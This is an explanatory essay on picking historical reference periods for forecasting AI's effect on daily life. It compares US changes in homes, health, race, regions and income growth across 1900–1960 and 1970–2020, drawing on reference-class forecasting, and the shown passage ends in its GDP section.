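# Choosing historical reference periods when forecasting how much AI will change daily life

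## What is a reference period, and why does it matter for forecasts of AI?

A reference period is a stretch of past years that a forecaster uses as a guide to how fast life will change. Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change daily life usually start from one, because the AI systems now in wide use are only a few years old. Two common choices are 1900 to 1960 (the early period), when Americans' homes, travel and health changed enormously, and 1970 to 2020 (the late period), when by most accounts they changed less.

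Forecasts of AI's effects differ widely. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the newsletter writer Lambert (2026) expects the average American's home, appliances, relationships and vehicles to look much the same in 50 years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. Both sides argue from history. Lambert points out that the industrial revolutions gave ordinary people cheap clothing, indoor plumbing and better light, and sees nothing so tangible from AI yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse list what appeared between 1925 and 2025 and imagine it all happening in the ten years after 1925, with astronauts walking on the Moon in 1929.

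A decent reason to look at the past is that people are bad at imagining technologies they have never seen. In *Technology over the long run*, Roser (2023) points out that medieval people could not have pictured switching on an electric light. The past at least gives us examples of how much things can change, but there are so many that it is hard to choose among them.

### The outside view and the inside view

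In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky separated two kinds of information that a forecaster can use. Case data describe the particular thing being forecast, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Base-rate data describe how similar things turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. The past cases that a forecaster treats as similar are the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in that class. A reference period is a reference class made up of years. Kahneman and Tversky later called reasoning from the details of the case the "inside view" and reasoning from the record of similar cases the "outside view".

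In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared. Fox, whose own guess had been as optimistic as the rest, recalled that about 40 percent of them had never finished and that the others had all taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the book.

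Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke. He claims only that the outside view gives a forecaster a roughly correct estimate if the forecaster has chosen a proper reference class. Choosing one is easy for a textbook project, but it is most of the difficulty in forecasting the effects of AI.

The inside view tends to make forecasts too optimistic. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a building, which opens on time only if materials arrive on schedule, workers don't strike and bad weather doesn't interrupt work. Each mishap is unlikely, but at least one is likely to happen. (If there are ten independent obstacles, each with a one in ten chance of occurring, the chance of some delay is 65 percent.) Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, likewise attribute overly optimistic forecasts to anchoring on plans and scenarios while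 neglecting past statistics.

A forecast of AI's effect on daily life has the same structure. The systems must become capable, firms must build products on them, and households must want those products and be able to afford them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress how long this causal chain is. They give the example of a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on what 2026 would look like. They judge its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, which Kokotajlo conceded. One essay is thin evidence, but it fits the worry that detailed knowledge of AI systems is a poor guide to what people will do with them.

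Few forecasters would throw the inside view away, and Kahneman and Tversky did not want them to. They proposed pulling the intuitive guess towards the average of the reference class:

estimate = class average + r × (intuitive guess − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and their outcomes. The forecast is the class average if r is 0 and the original guess if r is 1. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies in a category where the average is 4,000. He thinks he could say which of two manuscripts would sell better 80 percent of the time, which they convert into an r of about 0.6 (2 × 0.8 − 1). The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

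Much of the disagreement over AI forecasts is about r, the correlation a forecaster expects between predictions and outcomes. Forecasters who trust detailed arguments about AI set r high and barely adjust their forecasts towards the historical average. Those who remember earlier failed predictions set it low and adjust more. Neither group can calculate r, because no one has a long list of past forecasts about comparable technologies along with how they turned out. Kahneman and Tversky also acknowledged in 1977 that nobody had systematically tested their procedure for making this adjustment.

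They anticipated an objection that AI forecasters still raise: the method almost never predicts an exceptional outcome, one beyond anything in the record. They answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others exceptional. That is persuasive for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, who would raise many false alarms, but less so for someone forecasting a single technology, because missing the exception might do far more harm than a false alarm. Still, people have called plenty of inventions revolutionary, and anyone who makes that claim for AI should explain why it is justified this time.

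Reference classes are harder to find for long-term forecasts. Kahneman and Tversky considered some problems essentially unique, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia, and for these the forecaster has little except case data. They added that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant base rates, because the relevant outcomes lie in the future. They suggested rephrasing the question so that it has a reference class. For example, two unlike development projects are easier to compare by the percentage each went over budget than by their costs. Similarly, "how will AI change life?" has no reference class, but "how fast will income per person grow?" has one that covers a long period. The new question may, however, leave out what the forecaster cared about.

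### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes. Kahneman and Tversky used the example of a novel, which a publisher could compare with other books by the same author, books on the same topic or hard-cover novels in general. The broadest class has the most data but mixes unlike books. The author's own books are the closest match, but they are few, and the new one may sell better or worse than any of them.

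Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, writes that the probability of a proposition can change depending on how one classifies it. Hájek argues that versions of the problem affect both frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies in a class of events, and the rival accounts, including the view that probabilities are degrees of personal belief. Many had thought it affected only frequentism. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, note that the choice of class can change an estimate dramatically and that finite data do not generally single out one class as correct, so more data would not entirely solve the problem.

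AI is a piece of software, a labour-saving machine, a tool for scientists and a heavily advertised consumer product, and each description suggests a different historical comparison. Some modellers run the calculation with more than one comparison instead of choosing between them. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) contains one scenario in which AI affects long-run growth modestly, as earlier information technology did, and another in which it sets off a new industrial revolution. Comparing the two shows that the results depend on the reference class, but it doesn't settle which scenario to believe. People who argue about such choices without reaching agreement sometimes call it "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's comparison with a new one.

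### Which years, which people, which measure

A forecaster who uses "the early period" as a reference is choosing which years and people to include and what to count. Any one of these choices can be wrong while the others are right.

A 2013 thread on the forum Less Wrong, *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future*, shows how the choice of reference period can change a forecast. The opening post contrasted a coming century in which daily life changes vastly with one in which it stays more or less the same, and argued that reference class forecasting favoured the second. Other participants replied that this depended on how far back one looked. Wealth and technology have grown so persistently over the past few centuries that continued upheaval is business as usual, and one participant calculated that extending existing growth rates would make the world more than 30 times richer by 2100.

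The choice of people matters as much. Most discussion of the two periods concerns Americans, but in the half-century after 1970, which many Americans remember as fairly uneventful at home, China went from mostly rural to mostly urban. A contributor to the Less Wrong thread suggested that well-off, technically minded people may seldom be shocked by change within a lifetime, while isolated hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers often have been. A base rate taken from the average American is a poor guide to how much life will change for a farm labourer in Bihar or for the poorest tenth of Americans.

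Two participants in the thread agreed on nearly all the facts about ancient Rome but reached opposite conclusions about how much life has changed since, because they measured change differently. One thought human experience had not fundamentally changed in thousands of years, because love, fear and ambition feel as they always did. The other listed world population (20 times larger), life expectancy (about three times longer, by the participant's estimate), literacy, travel and the near-disappearance of famine from most countries. Once they saw that they were using different measures, they had little left to argue about except which measures mattered.

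Part of the difference between Lambert and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is of this kind. Lambert's prediction concerns houses, cars and families, while the paper's concerns the rate of discovery and invention. The paper's list for 1925 to 2025 includes Gödel's incompleteness theorems and satellite reconnaissance, neither of which changed home life. Both predictions could in principle come true, at least for a while, if discoveries came much faster than new products reached people's homes.

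### The economic measures

Most numerical comparisons between periods rely on a few economic statistics. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value that a country's industries add, meaning the value of what they sell minus the energy, materials and services they buy to make it. GDP per person is that total divided by the population. Economists remove the effect of rising prices before comparing years.

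Labour productivity is output per hour worked. GDP per person equals labour productivity multiplied by hours worked per person, so income per person can rise when people become more productive or when more of them take jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, reports labour productivity for the business sector, which excludes government, private households, non-profit institutions and the housing services that homeowners get from their own homes.

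Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in labour, capital and other measured inputs does not explain. Labour productivity can rise because workers have more machines, or more education, or because the economy gets more from the same workers and machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics separates these as follows:

labour productivity growth ≈ total factor productivity growth + capital's share × growth in capital per hour + labour's share × growth in workers' skills

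In an invented example, capital receives a third of income and labour two thirds, capital per hour worked grows 3 percent a year, and the index of skills grows 0.3 percent. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of annual growth in labour productivity and skills for 0.2. If labour productivity grows 2 percent a year, the remaining 0.8 points are growth in total factor productivity. Economists often treat this remainder as a measure of technical progress, but it also includes better management, economies of scale, the movement of workers and capital to more efficient uses, and any error in measuring the inputs.

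A general-purpose technology is one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet as examples, and argues that AI meets every condition. The label is useful, but it doesn't settle which period to compare AI with, because it covers both electricity, which belongs mainly to the early period, and the computer, which belongs mainly to the late one. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and all of these technologies except the steam engine arrived during that time. On that measure, the choice of period hardly matters. Jones nonetheless thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth.

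Growth rates are percentages, so it is easy to misstate a change in them. The usual formula, given in Eurostat's *Percentage change* (2021), is to divide the later number by the earlier one, subtract 1 and multiply by 100. If growth rises from 2 percent a year to 3 percent, it has risen by one percentage point, but by 50 percent. The distinction matters because an economy growing 2 percent a year is about 2.7 times its original size after 50 years, while one growing 3 percent is about 4.4 times its original size.

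### Two periods chosen with hindsight

The early period lasts 60 years and the late period 50, so totals for the two are not comparable. If income grew 2 percent a year in both, it would multiply by about 3.3 in the early period and 2.7 in the late one, which a careless reader might mistake for a slowdown. Annual rates avoid this problem. Counts of inventions or household changes also need to be converted to annual rates, but seldom are.

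The 1960s belong to neither period. Suppose, for illustration, that some measure grew 2.5 percent a year in the early period, 3 percent in the 1960s and 1.5 percent in the late period. The gap between the periods is one percentage point. Adding the 1960s to the late period shrinks the gap to 0.75 of a point, and adding them to the early period widens it slightly. An argument that depends on the gap should hold whichever period the 1960s are added to.

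Hindsight is harder to correct for. Writers chose these dates after seeing what happened, because the contrast was striking. Kahneman and Tversky's account of regression towards the mean applies here. Firms that did exceptionally well last year will on average do less well this year, because part of their success was luck. Likewise, a forecaster who picks the most eventful 60 years available should expect the next 60 to be somewhat less eventful, and one who picks an unusually quiet half-century should expect the next to be more eventful. The size of the adjustment depends on how much of the difference between periods is due to chance rather than to lasting causes, such as a shortage of new ideas.

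People living through a period also don't have the label that later writers give it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on Jones's essay, asks whether anyone who knew in 1970 that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper over the next half century would have predicted that US growth would stay at 2 percent. Probably few people would have predicted that.

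In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) suspects that people are also biased toward historical parallels with reassuring endings. For example, they invoke the nuclear arms race knowing that governments managed to contain it. American life became on the whole healthier and more comfortable between 1900 and 1960, and richer between 1970 and 2020, so a forecaster who chooses between these two periods has already assumed that the change will be an improvement.

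## How did daily life change from 1900 to 1960 and from 1970 to 2020?

In 1900 most American families carried water into the house by hand, lit their rooms with lamps and used a privy. By 1960 nearly all had taps, electric light and a flush toilet, and most had a telephone, a car and a television. Families in 1970 already had almost all of these things, and by 2020 they had added air conditioning, computers and the internet.

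In the table below, the household shares for 1900 are estimates by the economist Stanley Lebergott, as given in the congressional Joint Economic Committee's staff report *The U.S. Economy at the Beginning and End of the 20th Century* (1999). Most of the later household shares are from the national housing census, as reported in Devaney's *Tracking the American Dream* (1994) and the Census Bureau's *Housing Units*. The life expectancy figures are from *Life expectancy at birth, age 65, and age 75* by the CDC, the US public health agency, and from National Vital Statistics Reports' *Life expectancy, by age, race, and sex* (2019). The shares for farm work, computers and the internet are round numbers.

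| | 1900 | 1960 | 1970 | 2020 (or latest year shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with electricity | 3% | 94% (1950) | nearly all | 99% (late 1990s) |
| Homes with piped water | 24% | 93% | at least 93% | 99% (late 1990s) |
| Homes with a flush toilet | 15% | 90% | 96% | 99% (late 1990s) |
| Homes with a refrigerator | about 0 | 80% (1950) | at least 95% | at least 99% (1990) |
| Homes with a telephone | 5% | 78% | 87% | 98% (2000) |
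| Homes with a car | 1% | 78% | 83% | 90% (2000) |
| Homes with a television | 0 | 87% | 96% | nearly all |
| Homes with air conditioning | 0 | 12% | 36% | 71% (1991) |
| Homes with a computer and internet | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 90% |
| Workers employed on farms | about 40% | about 8% | about 4% | under 2% |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | about 100 (c. 1915) | 26 (1959) | 20 | 5.4 |
| Life expectancy at birth, years | 47.3 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 78.8 (2019) |
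| Further years expected at 65 | 11.9 | 14.4 | 15.0 | 19.6 (2019) |
| Fastest ordinary way to travel | train | jet | jet | jet, no faster |

Some cells have earlier dates because the census drops a question once almost everyone answers yes. It last asked about electric lighting and refrigerators in 1950, and about televisions in 1970.

### Homes

Running water spread steadily, from 24 percent of homes in 1900 to 69 percent in 1940 and 93 percent in 1960, or roughly 12 percentage points a decade. Flush toilets spread at almost exactly the same rate. Appliances spread in bursts, with mechanical refrigerators going from 44 to 80 percent of homes in the 1940s and televisions from 12 to 87 percent in the 1950s, according to Devaney.

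Many older living conditions were still common in 1940. That year, 31 percent of homes had no running water and 44 percent had no bathtub or shower of their own. Coal heated 55 percent of homes and wood another 23 percent, so Devaney counts coal shovels and axes among that year's essential household tools. By 1970, coal and wood together heated 4 percent of homes.

The 1960s, which belong to neither period, seem to have continued the changes of the 1950s. The share of homes with air conditioning tripled, the share with automatic or semi-automatic washing machines rose from 39 to 60 percent, and the share with clothes dryers rose from 17 to 42 percent. After 1970, much of the change that the census recorded was in households getting a second of something they already had. Between 1970 and 2000, the share of homes with two or more vehicles rose from 35 to 55 percent (the later figure includes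 vans and pickups). The typical renter's housing costs rose from 20 percent of income in 1970 to 26 percent in 1990, and Devaney writes that by then the main worry about American housing had moved from its plumbing to its cost.

A crude way to compare the two periods is to count the household goods in the table that went from a minority of homes to a majority. Seven did so in the early period (electricity, piped water, the flush toilet, the refrigerator, the telephone, the car and the television), and three in the late period (air conditioning, the computer and the internet). That is about 1.2 goods a decade in the early period and 0.6 in the late one, so by this measure the early rate was about twice the late rate.

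But the count depends heavily on which goods are listed. Mobile phones, clothes dryers, dishwashers and microwave ovens also reached most homes after 1970, and adding those four brings the late period to 1.4 goods a decade. Adding radios, bathtubs and central heating would then put the early period ahead again. Changing the list may not settle the comparison, because a count gives a dishwasher the same weight as a flush toilet, and few people consider them equal.

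### Health

Life expectancy at birth rose by 22.4 years between 1900 and 1960, or 3.7 years a decade. Between 1970 and 2019 it rose by 8 years, or 1.6 a decade, which is less than half the earlier rate. The comparison stops at 2019 because the pandemic cut life expectancy sharply in 2020.

Most of the early gain in life expectancy came from fewer children dying. Around the First World War, about 1 in 10 American babies died before their first birthday, and the rate for minority babies approached 1 in 5, according to the Population Reference Bureau (PRB 2002). By 1959 the national rate had fallen to 26 per 1,000, according to the Census Bureau's *Live Births, Deaths, Infant Deaths, and Maternal Deaths* (2003). A death in infancy lowers the average far more than a death at 70, so reducing infant deaths raises life expectancy at birth quickly.

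The pattern was different for adults. The table below, based on National Vital Statistics Reports figures, shows how many years remaining life expectancy rose per decade at each age.

| Age | Gain per decade, 1900–02 to 1959–61 | Gain per decade, 1969–71 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 3.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 20 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 65 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Gains were about equally fast in the two periods at around age 30. For older people they were faster in the late period, and at 65 they were more than twice as fast. The figures for 1900–02 cover only ten states and the District of Columbia, so the early gains are less certain than the later ones, but only a large error would reverse the pattern at 65. A forecaster who says health stopped improving much in the late period is describing the trend for babies.

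Even the comparison of infant mortality depends on whether one measures the proportional or the absolute fall. Deaths per 1,000 births fell from 100 in about 1915 to 26 in 1959, and from 20 in 1970 to the 5.4 that *Infant Mortality in the United States, 2021* (2023) reports for 2020. Both are falls of about three quarters, but the earlier one meant 74 fewer deaths per 1,000 births and the later one about 15 fewer. The absolute fall surely matters more to parents, since the earlier change made a common family tragedy uncommon. Doctors trying to prevent the remaining deaths may find the proportional fall more informative.

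The gains in the late period were also uneven over time. Life expectancy at birth rose by 2.9 years in the 1970s, more than the 2.6 years it gained from 1950 to 1970. From 2010 to 2019 it rose only from 78.7 to 78.8.

### Having a thing and having a better one

The economist Robert Gordon gives the fullest account of the early changes in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, though he treats the century from 1870 to 1970 as special, rather than 1900 to 1960. *The end of economic growth* (Gordon, 2016), an extract from the book, describes that century as a revolution that freed households from daily manual drudgery, darkness and isolation. A reviewer for the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that GDP does not count many of the gains he describes at all, such as the fall in infant deaths that followed running water and sewers.

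Gordon argued in a 2012 paper that many of these changes could happen only once. Americans moved to cities, began to travel by jet, stopped carrying water and came to live at an even temperature all year. Water is the clearest example. According to Boston Fed figures, a housewife without a tap had to haul about 10,000 gallons a year into the kitchen, laundry and bath. That is about 27 gallons a day, or more than 40 tons a year. The first tap in the house ended this work, so a better tap in 1990 could save a little water but no more hauling.

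Several writers have made the same point from their own memories. Phil Price, posting as Phil (2014) on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, read a 1969 crime novel set in its author's present and assumed from the cover that it dated from the 1990s or later. He was puzzled when a character's hundred-thousand-dollar house was meant to sound expensive. The characters drove to shopping centres, worked from nine to five and flew on holiday, and he saw nothing apart from the prices to date the book.

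Price compares this with the years from 1910 to 1960. In 1910 there were 8 telephones for every 100 Americans, most people had never ridden in a car, most roads were unpaved and people had ice delivered. His grandfather grew up pumping water by hand and lived to fly in a jet and watch men walk on the Moon. Price claims that life for most Americans since the 1960s is "not even very *different*", whether or not it is better. This differs from the familiar claim that living standards have stagnated. He admits that he cannot think of a way to measure how different life is, and that he has no reply to someone who thinks wireless internet matters as much as the first telephone.

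The economist Paul Krugman used his kitchen, in a 2011 passage that the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion's *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime*. The people who owned the kitchen in 1957 had no microwave, but otherwise, Krugman thinks, they lived much as he did. In 1918, a further 39 years back, an American family bought ice from a horse-drawn wagon and had no broadcast radio. Krugman was being generous to the late period, since 54 years separated him from the 1957 owners. (He adds that nearly half of Americans lived on farms in 1918. That is probably the share who lived in the countryside, whether or not they farmed. Price puts farmers at 30 percent of workers in 1910.)

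In a passage that Econlib quotes from his review of Gordon's book, former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers says that his grandmother would have been lost if she had gone back to her girlhood home, while he would miss little in his own childhood home. The comparison seems fair because each of them had once known how to live in the home they would return to. Summers adds that flights from Boston to Washington or London now take longer than they used to.

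All of these writers rely on the difference between getting something for the first time and getting a better version of it. Price says outright that televisions, cars and telephones have improved over the past 50 years, but that the improvement is small compared with the change from not having them to having them.

The distinction between new things and better versions of old ones is not firm, because almost any new thing is also an improvement on something older. A car can be seen as a better horse, and an electric light as a better oil lamp. In 1920, only 1 percent of American households had a mechanical refrigerator but 48 percent already had an icebox, so for many families the refrigerator was an upgrade. Similarly, one writer can call a smartphone a telephone that fits in a pocket, as Price does, while another calls it something new. It is more useful to ask which chore, danger or limit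 disappeared. The tap ended the hauling of water, the refrigerator ended ice deliveries and made spoiled food less common, and the second car meant that some families no longer had to share one. By this test, the early period still reduced physical labour much more, but the late period removed more chores, dangers and limits than Price's novel suggests.

### Screens and small improvements

Smith, who first published his essay in 2023, accepts that his kitchen looks much the same, but argues that what people do all day and whom they do it with have changed. He describes four differences from his childhood in 1990. People now spend hours a day looking at small screens, including at dinner with friends. They almost never get lost, because their phones show them where they are. They can look up nearly anything at once. When Smith wondered in 2003 what the Matterhorn looked like, he had a picture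 in seconds, but in 1990 he would have needed an encyclopedia or a library. Things that people type or photograph also tend to stay on record, so someone can lose a job at 35 over a remark made at 16.

The strongest part of Smith's argument is that the way people form relationships has changed. For nearly all of history, he writes, people befriended and married those who lived or worked nearby, even after they had telephones. Dating apps have since overtaken friends and work as the main way American couples meet. Television also kept people looking at a screen, but viewers could not talk to each other through it. If relationships matter most to happiness, as Smith believes, then a change in how people form them changes daily life at least as much as a new appliance does.

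Smith gives less evidence on quantities. He reports that American adults' daily time on social media more than doubled between 2008 and 2018, to over six hours, a figure so high that it probably covers everything people do online. There is better support for the finding that about a third of Americans say they are online almost constantly. But if six hours is roughly right for all online time, it is more than a third of a waking day, and people had to take those hours from something else.

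Like the two people on Less Wrong who argued about ancient Rome, Smith and Krugman hardly disagree about facts. Krugman judges change by the equipment in a home and the work it takes to run one, which changed slowly from 1970 to 2020, while Smith looks at attention, knowledge and companionship, which changed quickly.

Others defend the late period by adding up small gains. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *My Ordinary Life*, lists everyday improvements since about 1990. Hearing aids are much smaller, and Americans can buy them over the counter. Car theft is rarer, winter coats are thin and warm, suitcases have wheels, and restaurants no longer smell of smoke. Gwern suspects that cleaner air may be the most important item on the list. Gwern thinks everyone underrates these improvements because most of them removed irritations, which people soon forget once they are gone.

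This seems right as psychology, but the list is a flawed record of change from 1970 to 2020 because quite a few of the vanished irritations first appeared during those years. Nobody in 1970 had to clean a computer mouse every week, rewind a rented videotape, ration hours of dial-up internet or save a document every few minutes in case the machine crashed. Someone measuring change from 1970 should count the removal of the computer's early faults as part of the gain from the computer, not as an additional gain.

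Gwern's best example is the toilet. In 1992 Congress limited how much water a new toilet could use, and for years many new ones flushed badly. In 2002 two engineers organised a rigorous test and publicly ranked the models, and over the next two decades manufacturers fixed the problem. The table above misses both the decline and the improvement, because it measures only the share of homes with a flush toilet, which rose from 96 percent to 99 percent.

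A writer for the website HumanProgress argues that small gains add up quickly because they multiply. If batteries improve by 2 percent a year, energy production by 1.5 percent and steelmaking by 2 percent, a battery-powered steel tool that depends on all three improves by more than 5 percent a year and is twice as good within 15 years. The same writer concedes that aeroplanes fly no faster than they did 50 years ago but points out that they are far safer and cheaper. Lower fares also let families that could never have afforded to fly in 1970 take their first flight, so a cheaper version of an existing product can be a new experience for some people. In an extreme case given by the Joint Economic Committee, a three-minute coast-to-coast telephone call cost the average worker 90 hours and 40 minutes of pay near the start of the twentieth century and two minutes of pay by the end. Nearly everyone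 who made such a call in 1999 was doing something that only the rich could have done in their great-grandparents' day.

Daily life changed quickly in both periods compared with most of history. Phil recalls reading that a heavy load moved at about one mile an hour in the Roman Empire and at the same speed 1,700 years later. Roser writes that people in the distant past grew old with the technologies of their childhood, and that recent generations are the exception. The debate about 1970 to 2020 is over whether change slowed from an unprecedented pace.

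### Americans on other timetables

The average American household is a useful fiction, and some groups lived through their fastest changes at other times.

Married women are the largest of these groups. Fewer than 800,000 of them worked for pay in 1900, and 33.9 million did in 1998, according to the Census Bureau (1999). Their number grew more than 40-fold in a century when the population grew less than fourfold. About a fifth of American women were in the workforce in 1900, a little over a third in 1960, just over two fifths in 1970 and about three fifths by 2000, after which the share levelled off. The share therefore rose fastest from about 1960 to 2000, which covers the gap between the two periods and most of the later one. Krugman's kitchen looked much the same in 2011 as in 1957, but a woman who would probably have been at home at midday in 1957 was more likely to be at work by 2011.

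Those women's work at home had also become lighter during the early period, since they had carried most of the water, fuel and laundry. This saved fewer hours of housework than one might expect, as the next section discusses.

Complete plumbing (hot and cold piped water, a bath or shower, and a flush toilet) came late to the South. According to a Census Bureau bulletin, 68 percent of Southern homes lacked it in 1940, against 45 percent nationally. By 1960 the figures were 29 and 17 percent, which put the South roughly where the whole country had been in 1953. The Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables* show that even in 1970, at least 10 percent of homes in several states, most of them Southern, relied on a privy, a chemical toilet or a toilet in another building.

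These regional figures cover all Southern homes. Black Southerners were poorer than white ones, and local governments often left their neighbourhoods off the water and sewer lines, so their living conditions were almost certainly worse than the averages suggest. A housing census also could not record the changes that mattered most to them. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 changed where they could eat, sleep on a journey, go to hospital and vote. Phil argues that little has changed, but he makes an exception for the civil rights movement. Both laws date from the 1960s, so comparing 1900 to 1960 with 1970 to 2020 leaves out the years when the legal changes to daily life came fastest for millions of Black Southerners, along with much of the change in practice.

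Health by race is easier to track, at least nationally. The CDC figures for 1900 and 1960 cover everyone who was not white, while later ones cover only Black Americans, so the two sets are not fully comparable.

| | 1900 | 1960 | 1970 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White life expectancy at birth | 47.6 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 78.8 |
| Black life expectancy at birth (non-white before 1970) | 33.0 | 63.6 | 64.1 | 75.3 |
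| Gap in years | 14.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 3.5 |

Life expectancy rose more in the early period than in the late one for both Black and white Americans, but Black Americans gained 11.2 years after 1970, compared with 7.1 for white Americans. Black men's life expectancy fell from 61.1 to 60.0 years during the 1960s. Infant mortality still differed by race in 2001, when 14.0 of every 1,000 Black babies died in their first year, compared with 5.7 of every 1,000 white babies, according to National Vital Statistics Reports' *Infant, neonatal, and postneonatal mortality rates by race and sex* (2003).

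### Places that were catching up

Outside the United States, daily life can have changed more in the later period than in the earlier one. Life expectancy in India rose from a little under 50 years in 1970 to about 70 in 2020, almost exactly the rise Americans saw between 1900 and 1960, but in ten fewer years. In China it went from under 60 to about 78, and in South Korea from the low sixties to over 83, which is higher than the American figure. A South Korean born in the countryside in 1950 could easily have grown up without electricity, a telephone or a family car and retired in a high-rise flat with some of the fastest internet in the world. Such a person would find it hard to accept Price's claim that life has not been very different since the 1960s.

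Household goods followed the same course. HumanProgress reports that almost all of India now has access to electricity and that about 60 percent of Indonesian households have a refrigerator. About the same share of American households had one in the mid-1940s. These families are getting electricity and appliances for the first time, as American families did in the early period.

A country, region or family that lacks much of the available technology can change faster than one that has nearly all of it, because others have already done the slow work of developing it. By 1970 engineers knew how to build a power grid, doctors had vaccines and antibiotics, and factories could make refrigerators cheaply. A country without these things could adopt them all within a generation, while one that already had them had to wait for something new. Many poor countries nevertheless changed slowly between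 1970 and 2020.

Americans in the early period were also, in a sense, catching up with their richer neighbours. Seven household goods spread from a minority of homes to a majority between 1900 and 1960, and some American households already had five of them in 1900: electricity, piped water, the flush toilet, the telephone and the car. The household refrigerator and television were invented during the period, but much of what made it feel fast was the spread of things that a well-off family in Boston or Chicago could already buy in 1900. That partly explains why the changes in the table look so large, since rows that start near zero and end near 100 percent show the largest possible change.

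How fast daily life changes depends partly on the gap between how most people in a place live and how the best-equipped people already live. In 1970 that gap was small for the average American and large for the average Indian. No country has yet lived through the full change from AI, so for now nobody can copy a richer country that has. A forecaster who uses the rate of change in India from 1970 to 2020, or even in America from 1900 to 1960, is using a rate that people reached partly by adopting what others had already worked out.

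## Which measures show a slowdown after 1970, and which do not?

Growth in average US income barely slowed after 1970. Jones puts it at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, Gordon (2014) put the average for 1891 to 2007 at 2.0 percent, although he is the best-known advocate of the view that growth has slowed.

GDP per person grew by 2.0 percent a year in the early period and 1.8 percent in the late one, according to decade averages from the investment firm Crestmont Research (2025). Over 50 years, that gap would leave people about a tenth poorer than if growth had stayed at 2.0 percent. This is a much smaller slowdown than the record of homes and health might suggest, since most families got taps, electric light and cars in the early period and better versions of them in the late one.

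Other measures show a much larger slowdown, and one or two show change speeding up.

### GDP per person

When income grows at a steady percentage, the dollar gain gets larger each year. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) puts American income at about $3,000 a person in 1870, in 2009 dollars. If income had grown from there at exactly 2 percent a year, it would have risen by about $200 a year in the early period and $740 a year in the late one. Growth sped up when measured in dollars, but economists usually prefer percentages, since an extra $200 does far more for a family living on $5,000 than for one living on $50,000.

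GDP per person is also an average, and the typical family's income can grow at a different rate. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) compares several estimates of income growth from 1970 to 2014. In the most complete one, average income before tax grew 1.3 percent a year, while the income of the bottom 90 percent of adults grew 0.8 percent, or about 1.0 percent after taxes and benefits. In older estimates, which covered only about 60 percent of national income, the income of the bottom 90 percent fell slightly. Gordon also reports that 90 percent of Americans born in 1940 earned more than their parents, compared with about half of those born in 1980.

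Incomes became more equal in the 1940s, so the typical family's income probably grew faster than the average in the early period and more slowly than the average in the late one. Its growth therefore slowed more than growth in GDP per person did.

### Moving the dates by ten years

The small gap in GDP per person depends on which years each period includes. The table below uses Crestmont Research's decade averages and changes either the start or the end of each period, one at a time.

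| Change to the dates | Early period | Growth a year | Late period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1900–1960 | 2.0% | 1970–2020 | 1.8% |
| End ten years earlier | 1900–1950 | 1.9% | 1970–2010 | 1.8% |
| End later | 1900–1970 | 2.2% | 1970–2024 | 1.8% |
| Start ten years earlier | no figure | no figure | 1960–2020 | 2.0% |
| Start ten years later | 1910–1960 | 2.0% | 1980–2020 | 1.7% |

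A forecaster who compares 1900–1950 with 1960–2020 would conclude that growth in income per person rose slightly, while one who compares 1900–1970 with 1980–2020 would find that it fell by half a percentage point. Most of the difference comes from the 1960s. Income per person grew 3.2 percent a year in that decade, which raises the average for whichever period includes it.

The Great Depression and the Second World War would badly distort the growth rate of any period that began or ended in 1940. Income per person grew 0.2 percent a year in the 1930s and 4.2 percent a year in the 1940s. As a result, growth averaged 3.3 percent a year from 1940 to 1960, and less than half that from 1900 to 1940. The early period contains both the 1930s and the 1940s, so their effects roughly cancel out.

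Economists try to limit such distortions by comparing similar points in the business cycle. Jones measures from one peak to the next where he can, and gets growth of 2.5 percent a year for 1950 to 1973, 1.8 percent for 1973 to 1995 and 2.1 percent for 1995 to 2007. Gordon chose 1920, 1970 and 2006 because unemployment was close to 5 percent in all three years. These rules make the dates less arbitrary, but a period can still include a depression.

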